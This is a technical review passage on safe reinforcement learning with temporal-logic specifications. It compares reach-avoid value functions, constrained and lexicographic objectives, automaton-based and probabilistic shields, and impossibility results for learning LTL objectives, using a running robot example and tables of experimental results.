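### Drawing lots once

An undiscounted limit creates a different problem, which Omidi, Begum and colleagues (2026) describe in *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach—Avoid Problems*. In their example, an agent at the start can wait or try to leave. Trying keeps it there with probability 0.9. If it leaves, it fails with probability β and otherwise reaches the goal. The probability of failure must not exceed β(1 − β), which is 0.09 for β = 0.1.

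A stationary policy uses the same probabilities whenever it visits a state. If it tries with any positive probability, the agent eventually leaves the start and fails with probability 0.1. That exceeds the limit, so the only permitted stationary policy waits forever and never succeeds. Suppose instead that the agent decides at random once, before its first move, either to keep trying until it leaves (with probability 0.9) or to wait forever (with probability 0.1). It fails with probability 0.09 and succeeds with probability 0.81. As β approaches 0, the advantage of deciding this way approaches 1.

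Omidi and colleagues use a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, to compute the best policy under a risk limit, and prove that one random choice between two stationary policies is enough. The agent has to remember the result of that choice, so it may need more memory than the automaton state provides. Omidi and colleagues assume a known, finite model in which the agent can't leave the goal or failure states. The product for ¬h U g meets this last condition if the linear program treats *satisfied* and *failed* as the goal and failure states.

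A designer may not want such a policy, because the draw meets the limit by making the agent give up in a tenth of its runs. Each attempt the agent does make is as risky as before.

### Scoring a run by its worst moment

Adding up costs suits wear or energy use better than permanent failure, where a single violating step already decides the run. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, therefore replace the sum with a score based on the worst moment of the run. The designer supplies two functions of the state, for example signed distances. The function l is positive outside the goal and at most 0 inside it, and g is positive in forbidden states and at most 0 elsewhere. The score of a run, where lower is better, is

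min over τ of max{ l(s_τ), max over κ ≤ τ of g(s_κ) }.

For each possible finishing step τ, the inner maximum is the worst violation up to that step. The score is therefore at most 0 only if the agent reaches the goal without an earlier violation. This is the condition ¬h U g, except that the goal state must not be forbidden either. Reaching the goal later can't cancel a violation, so the designer doesn't have to weigh one against the other.

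The best achievable score satisfies a Bellman equation with maxima and minima in place of a sum:

V(s) = max{ g(s), min{ l(s), min over a of V(s′) } }.

Learning algorithms need discounting to converge reliably, so Hsu and colleagues multiply the right-hand side by γ and add (1 − γ)·max{l(s), g(s)}, as if the run ended in the current state with probability 1 − γ. They prove that this errs only on the cautious side, so if the exact solution of the discounted equation gives a state a value of at most 0, the agent can reach the goal safely from there.

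For the robot, let l be −1 at the goal and 1 elsewhere, and let g be 1 at the hazard and −1 elsewhere. A state n steps from the goal along a safe route then has a value of 1 − 2γⁿ. At γ = 0.99, the start of the long route has a value of −0.64, and the negative sign correctly indicates success. At γ = 0.95, its value is +0.28, and only states within 13 steps of the goal pass the test. Discounting can therefore make the test reject a safe route, but it can't make the test accept a violation. The method assumes deterministic moves, so it doesn't cover the gamble on the short route.

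Hsu and colleagues compared summed costs with a reach-avoid objective in a task where a point moves upward at constant speed and steers left or right around three boxes. The summed-cost agent received a cost of −1 for reaching the target and ρ for entering a box. With ρ = 1, it learned a reasonable set of safe starting positions, but its paths often passed close to the boxes. With ρ = 0.1, it learned much more slowly than the reach-avoid agent. The reach-avoid agent also had a higher final success rate than the agent with ρ = 1. These results cover 50 training runs, but the comparison is not entirely fair because the discount factor was 0.95 for summed costs and 0.9999 for reach-avoid learning, so only the summed-cost agent had reason to neglect a collision 50 steps ahead.

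The gap widened with two thin obstacles. When runs continued through a collision, the agent with summed costs succeeded only from positions near the target. Ending runs at a collision helped from positions toward the sides, but from directly below the obstacles the agent still drove into them. Hsu and colleagues suggest that the value changes too abruptly at a thin obstacle for the penalty to spread to the states before it. Crossing a thin obstacle also adds little to the summed cost, because the agent spends few steps inside.

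The guarantee no longer holds when a neural network approximates V. On a simulated lunar lander, the false-success rate was 20%. A false success is a state where the network predicts success but its own policy fails.

### Correcting for long tasks

Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, extend the approach to random environments. Their agent must reach the goal safely with at least a chosen probability p while using as little energy or effort as possible. The value V is −M at the goal and +M in a forbidden state. In other states it is normally γ times the average value of the next states. They prove that when V is negative, the probability of success is at least −V/M.

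At γ = 0.99, this bound is 0.818 for the robot's long route and 0.792 for the short one. This ranks the routes correctly, whereas a reward of 0 at failure ranked them incorrectly. The +M at the hazard corrects the ranking because it acts as a penalty as large as the reward for success, and a penalty of 0.74 is already enough here.

The bound becomes useless on long tasks. A run that succeeds after T steps contributes γᵀ, so a route that is certain to succeed after 200 steps has a bound of only 0.13. With a target of p = 0.5, every route of 69 steps or more appears to fall short. Pan and colleagues therefore divide −V/M by a compensation factor, the average of γᵀ over successful runs, which a separate network estimates. The corrected figure is 1 for the long route, which is exact, and 0.8 for the short route, whose true probability is 0.9. However, the corrected figure is no longer a certified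 bound.

The experiments used PPO, a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. The new method generally achieved lower costs than the alternatives, which included three constrained methods and PPO with a fixed multiplier, and its success rates were similar or higher. The tasks were deterministic navigation and flight, and walking with two simulated robots that had 10% noise in their actions. The cost limit for the constrained methods was the new method's average cost, which may have been hard for them to meet.

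Pan and colleagues also tried replacing their equation with one that gives 1 at the goal and 0 at failure, keeping the compensation factor in both cases. The success rate fell from 94% to 32% on the noisy Hopper and from 80% to 44% on a two-legged runner. They attribute the drop to sparse feedback. Their own equation can also give graded signals outside the goal, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the value at failure.

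The required probability p also has to be chosen carefully. On Hopper, the robot hardly moved at p = 0, while values from 0.1 to 0.7 gave high success rates at moderate cost. Between 0.8 and 1, noise made the cost rise steeply for little extra success.

### Avoidance as a hard constraint

*One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) argues that a negative reward at the end of a failed episode is ineffective for safety, especially when the task and the safety requirement conflict. Its method, GenZ-LTL, trains one policy to follow many LTL formulas. It breaks the automaton into subgoals, each with a label set to reach and others to avoid, and pursues them one at a time. For ¬h U g, the only subgoal is to reach g while avoiding h.

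The agent earns 1 for completing a subgoal. A separate signal h is 1 if the agent violates the subgoal and −1 otherwise, and V_h is the largest value of h along the run. The agent maximises reward subject to V_h ≤ 0 wherever it can satisfy that constraint. Where it can't, it minimises V_h. The multiplier on the constraint depends on the state, so the weight on safety can be high beside a forbidden zone and low far from it.

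How strict this constraint is depends on what V_h means when outcomes are random. If V_h is the worst possible outcome, it equals 1 on the robot's short route, and the constraint rules that route out. But the algorithm fits V_h to the maxima it observes by squared error, which gives an average. With a 10% risk of failure, the average is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and the constraint allows the short route. The average exceeds 0 only if failure is more likely than not. The difference between the worst case and the average matters less where actions have predictable results.

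Guo and colleagues compared GenZ-LTL with four methods that don't treat safety as a separate constraint. They used a 7-by-7 grid of letters and ZoneEnv, where a simulated robot drives between coloured zones. The table gives violation rates, with success rates in brackets, averaged over groups of four formulas. Each formula had five training runs, with 100 test episodes per run.

| Formulas | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL | RAD-embeddings | GenZ-LTL |
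|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, simpler | 3% (87%) | 0% (87%) | 4% (90%) | 0% (98%) |
| Grid, more complex | 11% (65%) | 1% (76%) | 7% (82%) | 0% (95%) |
| Zones, simpler | 5% (88%) | 4% (91%) | 4% (94%) | 1% (99%) |
| Zones, more complex | 9% (70%) | 3% (87%) | 0% (70%) | 1% (98%) |

The fourth method, LTL2Action, succeeded least often in every group. In the last row, RAD-embeddings had the lowest violation rate but did not finish about 30% of its runs, so ranking the methods by violation rate alone would have put the wrong one first.

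Differences were much larger on formulas for tasks that never end, tested in episodes ten times as long as in training. For "visit blue and green again and again, and never enter yellow or magenta", GenZ-LTL violated the prohibition in 7% of runs, GCRL-LTL in 37% and DeepLTL in 39%. If violations continued at the same pace, even GenZ-LTL would violate the prohibition in about half of all runs after ten times as many steps.

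A four-legged robot in the same zones also had to avoid falling. On the simpler formulas, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 95% of runs and DeepLTL in 9%. DeepLTL receives a negative reward for either a fall or a violation of the formula, and Guo and colleagues attribute its poor result to this.

The results are weaker evidence for this explanation than they appear, because GenZ-LTL differs from DeepLTL in several ways. It takes one subgoal as input instead of a sequence, and it merges its sensor readings into "reach" and "avoid", so it doesn't have to learn about each colour separately. An ablation removed this merging and tested the method on layouts where the forbidden zone lies between the robot and its goal. The reduced version was safer than DeepLTL, and the full version did better still. Testing the explanation would require a version that keeps the subgoals and merged readings but replaces the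 constraint with a penalty, and no such version was included. Guo and colleagues also report that the other methods' violation rates fell during training, so their signals had some effect.

An agent that takes one subgoal at a time may reach its first goal through a one-way door and then have no way to the second except through a forbidden zone. It is then in an irrecoverable state, even though it has not yet violated any constraint. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this greedy approach can miss a solution that exists.

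### Costs from automaton violations

PPO-LTL, the method of Zhang and colleagues, applies the Lagrangian update to automata more directly. Each rule has its own automaton, which produces a cost when the agent violates the rule. Rules that require reaching a goal keep producing costs until the agent gets there, so the agent can no longer avoid costs by waiting.

In ZonesEnv, a similar environment of coloured zones, the robot hit a wall at a rate of 4.3% with one setting of the method and 4.7% with another. With plain PPO, which has no constraint, the rate was 3.7%. These differences are too small to show which method is better, given only three random seeds and spreads of 2 to 3.5 percentage points.

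They are also weak evidence about the constraint. Hitting a wall reduces the reward, whereas costs come from violating the temporal rules, and the results table doesn't report those violations. The final multipliers were 0.0048 and 0.0018, so a cost of 1 counted for less than 0.5% of a reward of 1, and the agent was learning almost as it would with plain PPO. Tightening the cost limit from 0.05 to 0.03 raised the wall-hit rate from 4.3% to 6.7%.

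In CARLA, a driving simulator, a strict cost limit gave a lower collision rate than plain PPO but a higher collision count. The collision rate was 0.143 with the strict limit and 0.170 with a looser one, compared with 0.262 for plain PPO and 0.233 for a Lagrangian method without temporal rules. The strict version's results had a spread of 0.110 across three seeds. By count, it had 154 collisions, against 8 for plain PPO. The looser version completed 24% of its route on average, and plain PPO completed 1%.

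The ablations are similarly hard to interpret. A version without the collision rule had a collision rate of 0.159, lower than the looser full version. A variant with only a collision cost and no temporal rules completed 27% of its route on average, the most of any version, but with a spread of 30 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that balanced driving requires the combination of rules, but with three seeds per setting, the differences could be mostly noise.

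Their convergence theorem doesn't settle the question either. It shows that training comes within some distance of a point where the updates would stop, but part of that distance remains however long training lasts. The theorem doesn't state that the final policy respects the cost limit.

### Ranking satisfaction above reward

A limit on the failure rate can produce a worse policy than necessary even when the agent solves the problem exactly. In the earlier example, half of the runs offer a choice between a one-step route with a 1% risk of failure and a safe 20-step route. The other half offer only a one-step route with a 10% risk. Suppose γ = 0.99 and at most 5% of all runs may fail.

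The robot could take the safe route where there is one and attempt the 10% route in the other half. It would then succeed in 95% of runs and fail in 5%. But the best policy under the constraint takes the 1% route instead of the safe one, because that gains more discounted reward per unit of risk than attempting the 10% route. This uses part of the risk allowance, so the robot can attempt the 10% route only nine times out of ten. It still fails in 5% of runs, but it succeeds in only 90% and waits forever in the other 5%.

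A lexicographic objective avoids this by ranking the aims, so that a lower aim matters only among policies that are equally good on the higher ones. *Deep Policy Optimization with Temporal Logic Constraints* (Shah, Voloshin and colleagues, 2024) looks for the policy with the highest reward among those most likely to satisfy the formula. Under this objective, the robot takes the safe route where it exists and otherwise always attempts the other one. If the designer ranked avoiding failure first instead of satisfying the formula, the robot would wait forever in half of its runs.

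To train such a policy, Shah and colleagues go back to a single weighted sum, R + λV. Here R is the return from the task reward, and V is the eventually discounted reward for accepting states, which stands in for the satisfaction probability. They prove that the order holds for any fixed

λ > (R_max − R_min)/[ε(1 − γ)],

where R_max and R_min bound the reward per step and ε is the gap in V between the best policies and the next best. On the original map at γ = 0.99, V is 99 for the long route and 89.1 for the short one. With rewards between 0 and 1, λ must exceed about 10. If the short route had a risk of 0.1% instead of 10%, the bound would rise to about 1,010. Rare failures require a large weight here, just as they require a large penalty.

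The proof requires a positive gap. There is none if the agent can randomise, because it can take the short route with a tiny probability and get arbitrarily close to the best V. Shah and colleagues point out that a finite set of stationary policies always has a positive gap. In practice ε is unknown, and they treat λ as a setting to tune by hand, for instance by raising it until the learned policy hardly changes.

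With a weighted sum, the agent can also ignore the formula while it is learning. In one of Shah and colleagues' environments, an agent had to visit red, yellow and green zones in an endless cycle and avoid a blue one, while small purple regions gave an ordinary reward. The agent visited the nearby purple regions instead, because it received no reward for the formula until it had completed a whole cycle. It learned the task only after Shah and colleagues added rewards for progress through the automaton.

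### What a single reward still offers

A penalty works with any reinforcement learning algorithm and doesn't need a second value estimate, a cost limit or a step size for a multiplier. This saves little computing time, since PPO-LTL trained for 235 seconds in ZonesEnv and plain PPO for 226. Tuning the constraint is a greater burden. In CARLA, collision rates were 0.229, 0.143, 0.273, 0.170 and 0.395 as the cost limit rose from 0.001 to 0.5, so a designer could hardly have predicted which limit would work best.

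If the acceptable risk is zero and the agent can avoid failure, a separate constraint doesn't lead to a better policy in theory, because a large enough penalty gives the same optimal policies. In practice a constraint can do worse, as in the Safety Gym experiment, where an estimated penalty led to fewer collisions than two constrained methods.

In this case, the Lagrangian method's remaining advantage is that it finds a sufficient weight by itself. But with a limit of zero, λ can never decrease, because the measured cost can never fall below the limit. Suppose the robot has already learned the long route but still enters the hazard in one run out of a hundred because it explores. With α = 1, λ grows by about 0.01 per update, or 10 over a thousand updates, although the policy needs no correction. A small positive limit lets λ fall again, but then the robot may go back to alternating between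 the two routes.

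## When should an unsafe action be blocked instead of penalised?

An agent trained with a penalty or a constraint usually has to fail before it can learn to avoid failure. Li and Belta (2019), in *Temporal Logic Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Control Barrier Functions*, penalise an agent for entering the automaton's trap state and acknowledge that it has to explore that state to learn. A failure in a simulator only wastes computing time, but in the real world the first failure may destroy the robot or injure someone.

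A shield blocks or replaces an unsafe action before the agent carries it out, so it can prevent even the first failure. But unlike a penalty, it requires advance knowledge of which actions could lead to failure.

### Building a shield from an automaton

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses a program to build a game from the automaton that detects bad prefixes and an abstraction, a simplified finite model of the environment. The abstraction lists what could happen after each action and needs no probabilities or rewards. In each round of the game, the environment chooses an observation that the abstraction allows, and the agent chooses an action. The agent loses if the automaton reaches its failure state.

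The program then computes the winning region, the set of states from which the agent can avoid failure forever, whatever the environment does. It can start with all states except the failures, remove any state where every action might lead out of the set, and repeat the removal until the set stops changing. The shield allows only actions that are certain to keep the agent in the winning region.

On the robot's map, the environment may choose the hazard whenever the robot takes the short route, so the shield blocks that route, whether its risk is one in ten or one in a million. The robot can still wait or take the long route. The sheet ice isn't in the winning region either, so the shield blocks the step onto the ice, before failure becomes certain. With the short route blocked, the robot takes the long route at any discount factor above 0, and the designer doesn't have to calculate a penalty.

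Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this planning with a 100-litre water tank. Up to 2 litres per second flow in while a valve is open, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. Opening the valve could add 6 litres before the controller can close it again, so the shield prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres. The game for this small example has 602 states.

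The shield provably blocks no more than necessary. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the abstraction, a violation would then be possible whatever the agent did next. But this guarantee depends on the abstraction. If the real environment does something the abstraction rules out, the game counts as won and the shield stops restricting the agent.

### Before or after the agent's choice

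A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, while a post-posed shield checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it if it is unsafe. A post-posed shield also works with a trained policy that can't be retrained.

When a post-posed shield replaces an action, the learning algorithm still needs a reward value for the action the agent proposed. Alshiekh and colleagues consider using either a penalty or the reward that the replacement earned. Suppose the shield replaces the short route with the first step of the long one. If the proposal gets the replacement's reward, proposing either route is worth 0.818 at γ = 0.99, so the robot doesn't learn to prefer the safe one. A penalty of any size breaks this tie. The earlier threshold of 0.74 doesn't apply, because the robot now receives the penalty every time it proposes the short route, not only in the tenth of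 runs that would have failed.

In their experiments, penalising agents when the shield corrected their actions didn't always help. In a 15-by-9 grid with a moving opponent, some agents ranked three actions and the shield carried out the highest-ranked safe one. Only an agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties for corrections found the optimal path. In a 9-by-9 grid, one rule forbade standing on a bomb for more than two steps in a row, which requires memory. A shielded agent with penalties for corrections reached the maximum reward in that grid, while an unshielded agent with large penalties for unsafe actions did not.

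*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) records a value of 0 for every rejected action and lets a separate backup policy act instead. Its convergence proof assumes that rewards are never negative. If each move instead has a reward of −1, the long route is worth −18.2 at γ = 0.99, which is less than 0, so the robot would prefer to propose the short route and be rejected. The backup policy is designed only to avoid failure, so the robot might stay safe by waiting forever and never reach the goal. The same bias made early failure attractive when failure ended the step penalties.

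*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) argues that agents behind conventional shields get no information about which actions the shield rejected, and update their policies as if they had chosen the safe actions themselves. The paper proposes a shield that estimates how safe each action is. Because this shield is differentiable, the training algorithm can account for its effect.

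### Training and deployment need the same shield

Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that a post-posed shield must stay active after training, with or without penalties for corrections. Removing a preemptive shield is also risky, because the robot has never tried the short route and still has its initial estimate for it. If all estimates started at 0, the robot keeps taking the long route. If they started at 1 to encourage exploration, it takes the short route as soon as the shield is gone. Even a robot that starts at 0 may switch if it continues to learn, because at γ = 0.99 the reward still favours the short route.

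Adding a shield only after training can also leave an agent stuck at the edge of a forbidden region. Li and Belta used a control barrier function, which limits how fast an agent may approach such a region, and changed the agent's actions as little as possible to enforce this limit. Their simulated robot had to visit several goals without leaving a channel. When trained with the barrier, the robot never left the channel during training. Robots trained without it sometimes learned to go outside to avoid obstacles or reach goals. When Li and Belta switched the barrier on for 20 test runs, these robots succeeded less often because they tended to get stuck at the channel's edge.

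### Allowing some risk

A shield that blocks every risk may leave the agent with nothing useful to do. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare each action's risk with the lowest risk available. The risk of an action is the probability of failure if the agent takes it and then acts as safely as possible. Their shield allows an action if

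δ · risk(action) ≤ lowest available risk,

where δ is between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, the agent may take up to twice the lowest risk.

This rule doesn't help the robot, because waiting has a risk of 0 and the shield therefore blocks the short route at every δ above 0, even if the long route is closed. Jansen and colleagues suggest lowering δ when the agent stops making progress, but here that works only once δ reaches 0, when the shield blocks nothing.

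An absolute limit is easier to interpret. A limit of 10% allows the short route, but a limit of 5% blocks it even when there is no other way to the goal, and the probability of satisfying ¬h U g then falls from 0.9 to 0. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an absolute limit, but if no action meets it, the shield allows actions nearly as safe as the safest one. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which builds its shield from recorded data, has a similar fallback. Neither fallback would let the robot take the short route, because waiting always meets the limit.

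Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on Pac-Man, where ghosts chase the player through a maze. The penalty for being caught was 500 points with or without the shield, so the comparison shows what blocking adds to a large penalty. The table gives the share of games won during 300 training episodes.

| Maze | Ghosts | Penalty only | Penalty and shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% |
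| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% |

The shield looked only ten steps ahead, which wasn't enough to keep the player from being surrounded when there were three or four ghosts. Computing even those ten steps took about six hours for the largest maze.

### Small risks add up

A limit on the risk of each action doesn't limit the risk of a whole run. Suppose the robot must make 20 crossings, each with a 5% risk of failure, but can also stay safely where it is. A shield that allows any action with a risk of up to 5%, ignoring earlier risks, would allow every crossing, and the robot would fail in 64% of runs.

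Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that even a shield that remembers the past cannot guarantee safety and also allow every safe policy. In their example, the agent enters one of two rooms with equal probability. Each room has a safe action and a dangerous one that is certain to fail, and the permitted probability of failure is 0.5. A policy that takes the dangerous action in only one of the rooms is therefore within the limit. A shield that allows the dangerous action in both rooms also allows a policy that always fails, but a shield that blocks it in either room interferes with a policy that meets the limit.

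Heck and colleagues therefore build shields step by step from recorded histories, allowing as many further actions as the limit permits. These shields are safe and allow more actions than the cautious alternatives, but they may need many histories.

In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent plans its risk in advance, starting with a budget equal to the permitted probability of failure. With each action, it assigns a budget to every possible next state. Each budget must be at least an upper bound on the lowest failure probability achievable from that state, and their average must not exceed the current budget. In the two-room example, the agent can assign 1 to one room and 0 to the other. Because the agent commits to these budgets before it knows which room it will enter, the shield can allow either safe policy without allowing the one that always fails.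 Hamel-De le Court and colleagues extend this approach to environments with uncertain transition probabilities.

On the robot's map, each failure counts as 1 against the budget, so the short route, which fails 10% of the time, uses 0.1 on average. With a budget of 0.05, the robot may take the short route with probability one half. If the long route is closed, the robot can therefore succeed in 45% of runs. A 5% limit on each action's probability of failure would instead block the short route and leave the robot waiting forever.

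### When nobody knows the probabilities

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues estimate an interval for each transition probability and require safety for every value inside it. If the robot hits the hazard in 2 of 20 trials, a standard 95% interval for the risk runs from 1% to 32%. With a permitted risk of 10%, the robot may take the short route in at most 32% of runs. After 100 hits in 1,000 trials, the upper end of the interval falls to 12%, and the robot may take the short route in up to 83% of runs.

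The method also needs a way to rule out events that have never occurred. After 1,000 trials without a hazard, the upper end of the interval is still 0.37%, which could add up to a 7% risk over the 20 steps of the long route. The designer must therefore know either which transitions are possible or the smallest probability that any possible transition can have.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested two variants each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pacman. They sampled each action in each state between 10 and 20,000 times, with an overall confidence of 95%. They could not construct a robust shield for a slippery version of Pacman with few samples, but every robust shield they did construct met the required level of safety. Shields that used the estimated probabilities without intervals often broke the safety limit at small and moderate sample sizes. With more samples, the robust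 shields became less restrictive and rewards approached those with a fully known model. Each evaluation covered only 15 episodes, so the theorem is stronger evidence of safety than the measured rates.

The method can protect a real robot during training only because its samples, collected beforehand in a simulator, include dangerous actions.

### Handing control to a backup policy

Goodall and Belardinelli's method divides risk more simply. A task policy proposes an action, and the shield estimates the probability of failure if the agent takes it and then follows the backup policy forever. If the estimate is below the limit for that step, the agent takes the action. Otherwise the backup policy acts. The method trains the backup policy on a cost of 1 for failure, using eventual discounting so that late failures count as much as early ones.

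Their theorem guarantees that the probability of failure over a whole run stays within its limit if the limits for individual steps add up to no more than that limit. This can be very restrictive. If a 100-step run may fail with probability at most 0.15, dividing that equally allows 0.0015 per step, so the shield blocks the short route.

They therefore suggest carrying the unused budget forward and subtracting only the risk of immediate failure. As they describe it, this rule can let the total risk exceed the overall limit. Suppose the limit is 10% and an action leads with equal probability to room A, where the risk of failure is unavoidably 18%, or to room B, which is safe. The total risk is 9%, so the shield allows the action. The action carries no risk of immediate failure, so the agent still has a budget of 10% in room B and may take another 9% risk there. The overall probability of failure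 is then 13.5%. The shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues would have left the agent a budget of only 2% in room B.

Goodall and Belardinelli compared their method with the 2025 probabilistic shield, giving both methods the true transition probabilities. The table shows average returns, with the share of safe episodes in brackets.

| Environment | Required safety | Backup policy | Planned budgets |
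|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 96% | −21.4 (95.1%) | −26.0 (99.0%) |
| Bridge crossing | 95% | 1.00 (100%) | 0.93 (97.8%) |
| Colour bomb | 99% | 26.3 (99.7%) | 19.0 (98.5%) |
| Mini Pacman | 99% | 0.995 (99.7%) | 0.966 (99.3%) |

The backup method had higher returns throughout, which Goodall and Belardinelli attribute to its simpler set of choices. Each method fell slightly short of the required safety in one environment, by no more than the reported spread. Returns on media streaming were negative, so some rewards there were too, and the convergence proof therefore doesn't cover that task.

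Two other versions of the method don't need the true probabilities. One estimates them from experience, and the other learns the risk of each action directly. Neither guarantees safety from the first step. With estimated probabilities, the safety theorem requires the agent to try every action in every state many times. For the robot's 22 cells, a horizon of 20 steps and an error of 0.01, the formula gives several hundred million tries of each action in each state, ignoring constant factors. When the agent learns risks directly, its shield isn't reliable until it has learned what is dangerous.

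In the Atari game Seaquest, a neural-network version had higher returns than the methods it was compared with and a low violation rate. One rule required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. Encoding this rule requires an automaton with 31 states.

Hasanbeig and colleagues try to reduce the knowledge needed in advance. In their cautious learning method, the agent starts with limited knowledge of how its own actions work and observes the labels of nearby states. It uses both to predict failures, avoids actions that seem too risky, and allows itself more actions as it learns how they work. The researchers compare this to a trainee helicopter pilot who lifts off briefly, lands, and hovers a little longer each time. The method requires much less than a full model, but the agent can't predict a danger it hasn't observed yet. For example, a robot might enter a one-way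 corridor whose only exit leads through a hazard.

### Deadlines can force progress

The shields described so far enforce only the safety part of a specification. Under ¬h U g, they allow the robot to wait forever without ever reaching g, and GF a has no safety part for them to enforce. The reward still has to make the robot reach its goal.

Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, also enforce progress, using a logic with explicit time limits. One of their simulated robots had to visit a moving charging station at least once every 90 steps. Their barrier function compares the time left with the longest the trip could take, assuming the station moves away at top speed and disturbances slow the robot. When little time remains, the program corrects the robot's movement to bring it towards the station.

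The robot met this requirement in 99.56% of training episodes. In a harder task with two randomly moving targets and a charger, it did so in 95.2%. In both tasks, it earned less reward than an unconstrained robot because the visits took time. The method assumes that the robot can move in any direction and that the designer knows the maximum speeds and disturbances.

Most violations were late arrivals, which Yüksel and colleagues describe as extended deadlines. But under the formula as written, a missed deadline cannot be undone. A run that goes 91 steps without charging has a bad prefix, just like a run that enters a forbidden cell. The time limit turns "eventually" into a safety property, which lets a shield enforce it.

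The same change would stop the robot from waiting forever. If it must reach the goal within 30 steps, a shield can let it wait for ten steps and then force it onto the long route. If that route is closed, no shield can guarantee success, and the designer has to accept the risk of the short route or give up the task. A deadline also makes the specification stricter. For example, "visit a at least once in every 50 steps" rules out a robot that visits a every 60 steps forever, although that robot satisfies GF a.

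## What can no reward guarantee about avoiding failure?

Without the advance knowledge that a shield requires, an agent has to estimate the risk of failure from experience. Theorists usually describe how much experience is enough with a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee. The designer chooses a tolerance τ and an error probability δ. After N steps of experience, the algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − δ, output a policy whose score is within τ of the best possible. N may depend on τ, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, which are unknown. Algorithms with this guarantee exist for ordinary discounted rewards.

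Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that no such algorithm exists for the satisfaction probability of an LTL formula unless the formula is finitary. A formula is finitary if, for some fixed H, the first H steps of any run determine whether the run satisfies it. For example, "no hazard during the first 100 steps" is finitary, but G ¬h is not, because a run can violate it after any number of safe steps. The formula ¬h U g is also not finitary, because the robot may still be waiting for g after any number of steps.

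### Two environments that look the same

The proof uses pairs of environments like the following. A robot stands between two levers and must pull one at every step. In environment A, the left lever moves the robot to the goal cell with probability ε, and the right lever moves it to the hazard cell with probability ε. Otherwise the robot stays where it is. It can never leave the goal cell or the hazard cell. Environment B is the same with the levers swapped.

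A robot that always pulls the correct lever reaches the goal with probability 1, so it satisfies both G ¬h and ¬h U g, while one that always pulls the wrong lever enters the hazard with probability 1, however small ε is. Every policy's satisfaction probabilities in A and B add up to 1, because the pull that finally moves the robot is correct in exactly one of them. So no policy is good enough in both if the tolerance is below one half.

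Until a lever first moves the robot, its observations are equally likely in A and B. If nothing has happened after N steps, any algorithm therefore has at most a 50% chance of choosing a good policy in at least one of the two environments. The probability that nothing happens in N steps is at least (1 − ε)ᴺ, so the algorithm errs in that environment with probability at least ½(1 − ε)ᴺ. Keeping this at or below δ requires

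N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − ε).

For δ = 0.05, this is about 2.3/ε steps. The last two columns of the table compare the true failure probability of the wrong lever with its discounted failure at γ = 0.99.

| ε | Steps needed | Failure probability | Discounted failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 230 | 1 | 0.497 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,302 | 1 | 0.090 |
| 1 in a million | 2.3 million | 1 | 0.0001 |

No fixed N is enough for every ε. Better exploration doesn't help either, because the proof also applies to algorithms that can try any action in any state, as in a simulator.

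A larger penalty doesn't help, because it adds no information about the levers. The last column shows why discounted rewards are still learnable. With a penalty of 1 and ε at one in a million, the wrong lever lowers the return by only 0.0001, so an algorithm with a tolerance of 0.01 may choose either lever and stay within that tolerance. A penalty of 1,000 raises the difference to 0.099, but reducing ε to one in a billion brings it back to 0.0001.

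Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every non-finitary formula by looking for a run whose outcome can still change after any number of steps. A run without h satisfies G ¬h, but h could always come next. A run in which the robot waits forever violates ¬h U g, but the robot could still succeed after any step. They prove that every non-finitary formula has a run of one of these two kinds, and they use it to build a matching pair of environments.

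### Fifteen algorithms on two tasks

Yang and colleagues also measured how much experience existing algorithms need. They combined five reward schemes, including those of Bozkurt and colleagues and Hahn and colleagues, with three learning algorithms (Q-learning and two close relatives). In one task, the agent had to reach the good cell in a lever environment with ε between 0.1 and 0.001. The other task was a grid world with a goal, "sticky" cells where moves often fail, and cells that trap the agent forever. For each setting, they repeated training until they could estimate, to within about one percentage point, how often the learned policy came within 0.1 of the best satisfaction probability.

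In the lever environment, they tried 21 amounts of experience, from 10 to 100,000 steps. At each ε, the success rate rose from 0 to 1 as experience increased, but a smaller ε required much more experience before the rise. They report the same pattern for the other algorithms and for the grid. They call the growth in required experience exponential. But ε shrank by a constant factor from one setting to the next, so growth proportional to 1/ε, as in the lower bound, would also look exponential.

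These experiments confirm that the required experience depends on an unknown probability, but they don't test penalties. Both formulas had the form "eventually reach the goal", which has no bad prefixes, so the automaton had no failure state to penalise. The traps in the grid leave the specification pending, like the locked room described earlier.

### No discounted reward fits every environment

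Even with unlimited experience, an agent can learn the wrong policy if the reward ranks policies incorrectly. A discounted reward of 1 for success ranks them incorrectly when the safe route is long enough. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) prove in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that no other discounted reward avoids this problem.

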